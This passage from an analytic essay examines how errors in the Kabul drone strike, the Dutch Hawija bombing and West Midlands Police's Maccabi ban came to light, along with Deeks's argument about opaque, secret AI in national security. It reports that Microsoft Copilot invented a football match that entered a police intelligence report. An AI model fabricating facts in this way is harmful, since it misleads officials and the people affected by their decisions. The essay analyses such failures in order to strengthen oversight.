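On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The strike team had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours because it believed he was preparing a bombing for Islamic State. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike".

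The military had hours of video, which many people had watched live, but evidence outside its control changed the official account. The *New York Times* interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September, and a week later US Central Command admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

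The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the case. He had the necessary clearances, came from outside the units involved and interviewed 29 people. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He told reporters that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

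This seriously weakens the case that access to the original evidence will prevent errors. The team was watching the source itself, with no AI summary in between, and still interpreted ordinary behaviour as a threat. Said recommended giving someone the job of arguing against the team's interpretation before a strike. The process in Kabul failed at the fourth of the five steps from a link to a stopped error, because people had the evidence open but did not notice the mismatch.

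Said's full report remained classified. The *Times* sued under freedom of information law and obtained the strike video in January 2022. A year later it obtained parts of an earlier Central Command investigation, which recorded that within minutes of the strike, analysts had suspected civilian deaths. Nobody was punished, but the Pentagon offered the family payments and help with relocation. The case also contributed to the 2022 programme that created many of the civilian-protection posts the Pentagon has since cut.

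### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up and devastated the surrounding area, killing at least 70 civilians by most accounts. The factory was a real military target, so the dispute was about how much the Dutch knew about the people living nearby and the damage a secondary explosion might do.

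The Dutch defence ministry learned within weeks that civilians had probably died. The minister nevertheless told parliament that month that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes. The public found out only in October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* identified the aircraft as Dutch.

In January 2025, an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had too little information of its own to assess the risk to civilians. A Dutch officer could refuse any target, but this power was less useful than it appeared because the officer could not readily check the intelligence behind a target.

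Source links would have the same problem in a coalition, where allied staff may not be cleared to open them. A Dutch commission also cannot order an American agency to release the documents.

The commission also concluded that ministers had told parliament too little, too late and in part incorrectly. Weeks after the commission's report, the defence ministry announced that it had found video footage it had told the commission no longer existed. A register of recordings kept by an office outside the air force would have made that mistake less likely.

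### West Midlands Police, 2025

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned disorder at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told a parliamentary committee that the error came from an internet search and that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this. An officer had used Microsoft Copilot, which had produced the fictitious match. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, and signs that officers had looked for support for a decision they already favoured. The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

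Checking the claim required no clearance and very little skill, since football results are public. But it took about three months to find out how the claim had got into the report, and MPs were given a wrong answer during that time. A basic operation log could have shown how it got there on the first day, if the force had kept one and checked it.

The invented match was only one of the grounds for the advice, so removing it might not have changed the decision. The truth came out only after the game, which the supporters had missed.

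### The same questions for each case

| Case | Record | Who read it first | When the main error became public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Radar and identification data | Navy investigators | Under seven weeks | Research on displays and stress; payments in 1996 |
| Kabul | Drone video | The strike team | 12 days, through a newspaper | New policy on civilian harm; offers of payment |
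| Hawija | Target intelligence, damage assessments, video | US and Dutch officers | Over four years | Ministers admitted that parliament had been misinformed |
| West Midlands | Police intelligence report | The safety group | Weeks; about three months for AI's role | The chief constable left |

In three of the four cases, outsiders with independent evidence forced the correction. The Vincennes is the exception, although everyone knew at once that an airliner was missing, and Iran had strong reason to pursue the matter. The quality of the internal record had little to do with how quickly errors were corrected. The drone video from Kabul was detailed, but officials looked at it again only because journalists had a different recording.

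These four cases are well-known failures, so they can't show how often internal reviewers catch mistakes in time to prevent harm. Such successes would rarely become public.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national-security lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why AI could make this kind of correction rarer. In her title, the inner box is the AI system, whose outputs even its users often cannot explain. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps legislators, judges and the public from learning how the government uses the system.

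Opacity and secrecy each block a partial solution to the other. Outsiders can test an opaque civilian system, compare its results across many people and publish what they find, as researchers have done with chatbots, but they can't do this with a secret system. A cleared overseer can ask an official for the reasons behind a secret human decision, but an official who relied on an opaque system may have no better reason to give than that the system recommended it. Deeks fears that governments could then use systems that are unlawful or work badly without anyone being able to find out.

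Deeks accepts that much of the secrecy is necessary. Her proposals include a stronger legal framework for Congress to oversee high-risk uses of AI, and more pressure from less traditional sources, such as allies and technology companies.

Secrecy, the outer box, was the main obstacle to checking the decisions in these four cases. Investigators could replay the Vincennes tapes, and anyone who saw the Kabul video could form a view of it. At Hawija the Dutch faced an ally's secrecy as well as their own. The West Midlands Police case is the only one with a language model, and a list of fixtures was enough to show that Copilot had invented the match, without knowing why it had done so.

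This suggests that source links can reduce the inner problem for claims that a document can confirm or refute. Readers can check whether such a claim is true, which is easier than working out why the model produced it. Deeks's argument is stronger for systems that score or rank. If a model weighs hundreds of small signals and rates a house as 87% likely to be a command post, no single source can confirm the number, and a reader who opened every link would still not know how the model had combined the signals. An inspector could test whether about 87% of the houses with that rating are command posts, but this requires a reliable record of what each building was. Armies often lack such records, especially for buildings they have destroyed.

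### Inspectors, committees and closed courts

The usual reply to Deeks is that inspectors with security clearances, legislative committees and courts that sit in private can all examine secrets on the public's behalf. Their record in these cases is mixed.

Inspectors with security clearance are good at establishing facts. Fogarty and Said both obtained records that no outsider could have demanded. But someone inside the institution set the terms of their inquiries, and each investigated a single disaster after it had become notorious. The lawyers who audited the FBI's searches of surveillance data were in a stronger position because they read the logs every week, whether or not anyone had complained. Even with full access, an inspector can be answering too narrow a question. According to Kumar, American inquiries from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to a 2019 strike at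 Baghuz, in Syria, concentrated on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes.

Legislative committees are more independent but usually have less access to records. The Dutch parliament got an inaccurate answer in 2015 and had no way of knowing it was inaccurate. British MPs did better with West Midlands Police, largely because they could compare what the chief constable told them with public facts. After Kunduz, a German parliamentary inquiry questioned the pilots, the interpreter and a surviving tanker driver. Hanan told the European court that prosecutors should have questioned them too.

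In June, Amnesty International USA (2026) accused the Pentagon of "stonewalling Congress" over Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had called in March for a hearing that would cover the role of AI and automated systems in choosing targets. Even a successful hearing would not replace a proper investigation. Just Security's analysis of US strikes on suspected drug boats supports congressional oversight but notes that international law separately imposes a duty to investigate.

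Congress does get some regular information, including the Pentagon's annual report on civilian harm. The report published in August 2026 acknowledged that US operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, objects that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims. Legislators can compare the Pentagon's totals with outside counts, but they would need the records of individual strikes to find out why the figures differ.

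Closed courts are the least tested reply, because none of the four cases reached one. Judges can handle classified logs and order changes, as they do on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which receives the FBI audit results. British courts can go further in some civil cases and appoint a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with that party.

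That restriction would make it harder to challenge the evidence in a targeting case. Suppose the secret file relies on a phone call in which a man promises to "bring the pipes". His widow might be able to explain that he was a plumber, but the advocate could not ask her about the call. In the United States, claimants would have trouble getting a court to review the decision at all. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to review the 1998 American strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, ruling that such decisions belong to the elected branches of government.

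### Notice, access, a forum and a remedy

Notice, one of the four requirements for a challenge, includes knowing who carried out a strike and why. People harmed in a strike usually know that it happened, but the people of Hawija waited more than four years to learn which country's aircraft had bombed them. People outside the force normally get no notice from an operation log unless a rule requires someone to contact those affected when an entry turns out to be wrong.

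Access to the records came late in every case, and much of it was through people with no official role. Ahmadi's relatives learned much about his death through a newspaper that could afford to sue. Hanan's lawyer received the prosecutors' file after they had closed the investigation. Links and logs would make such files easier to follow, but someone would still have to release them. A version without source names and technical details might be enough for a family that wants to know what the attackers believed about their house and when they had last checked.

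Even where a forum for challenging a decision exists, victims cannot always use it. On 20 July 2026, six UN human rights experts wrote to the US government about Minab and raised, among other concerns, its obligation to investigate attacks that cause civilian casualties. In the letter, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), the experts asked for a reply, but they cannot compel one.

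The Minab families have a court hearing in Iran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that their lawyers presented enrolment records, satellite images and an expert's analysis of missile debris, and that survivors testified. The defendants did not appear. Iranian courts are not independent of the government. This one also had none of the American records, so it could more easily establish that the building was a school than why US forces struck it. If the court awards damages, the families will find them very hard to collect.

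Most remedies were payments without an admission of fault, or new procedures for future operations. Human Rights Watch says a government responsible for violating the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Germany paid $5,000 per person after Kunduz. Because the payments were voluntary, they did not depend on any court accepting Hanan's challenge, and his family could have received the same sum if nobody had kept a record.
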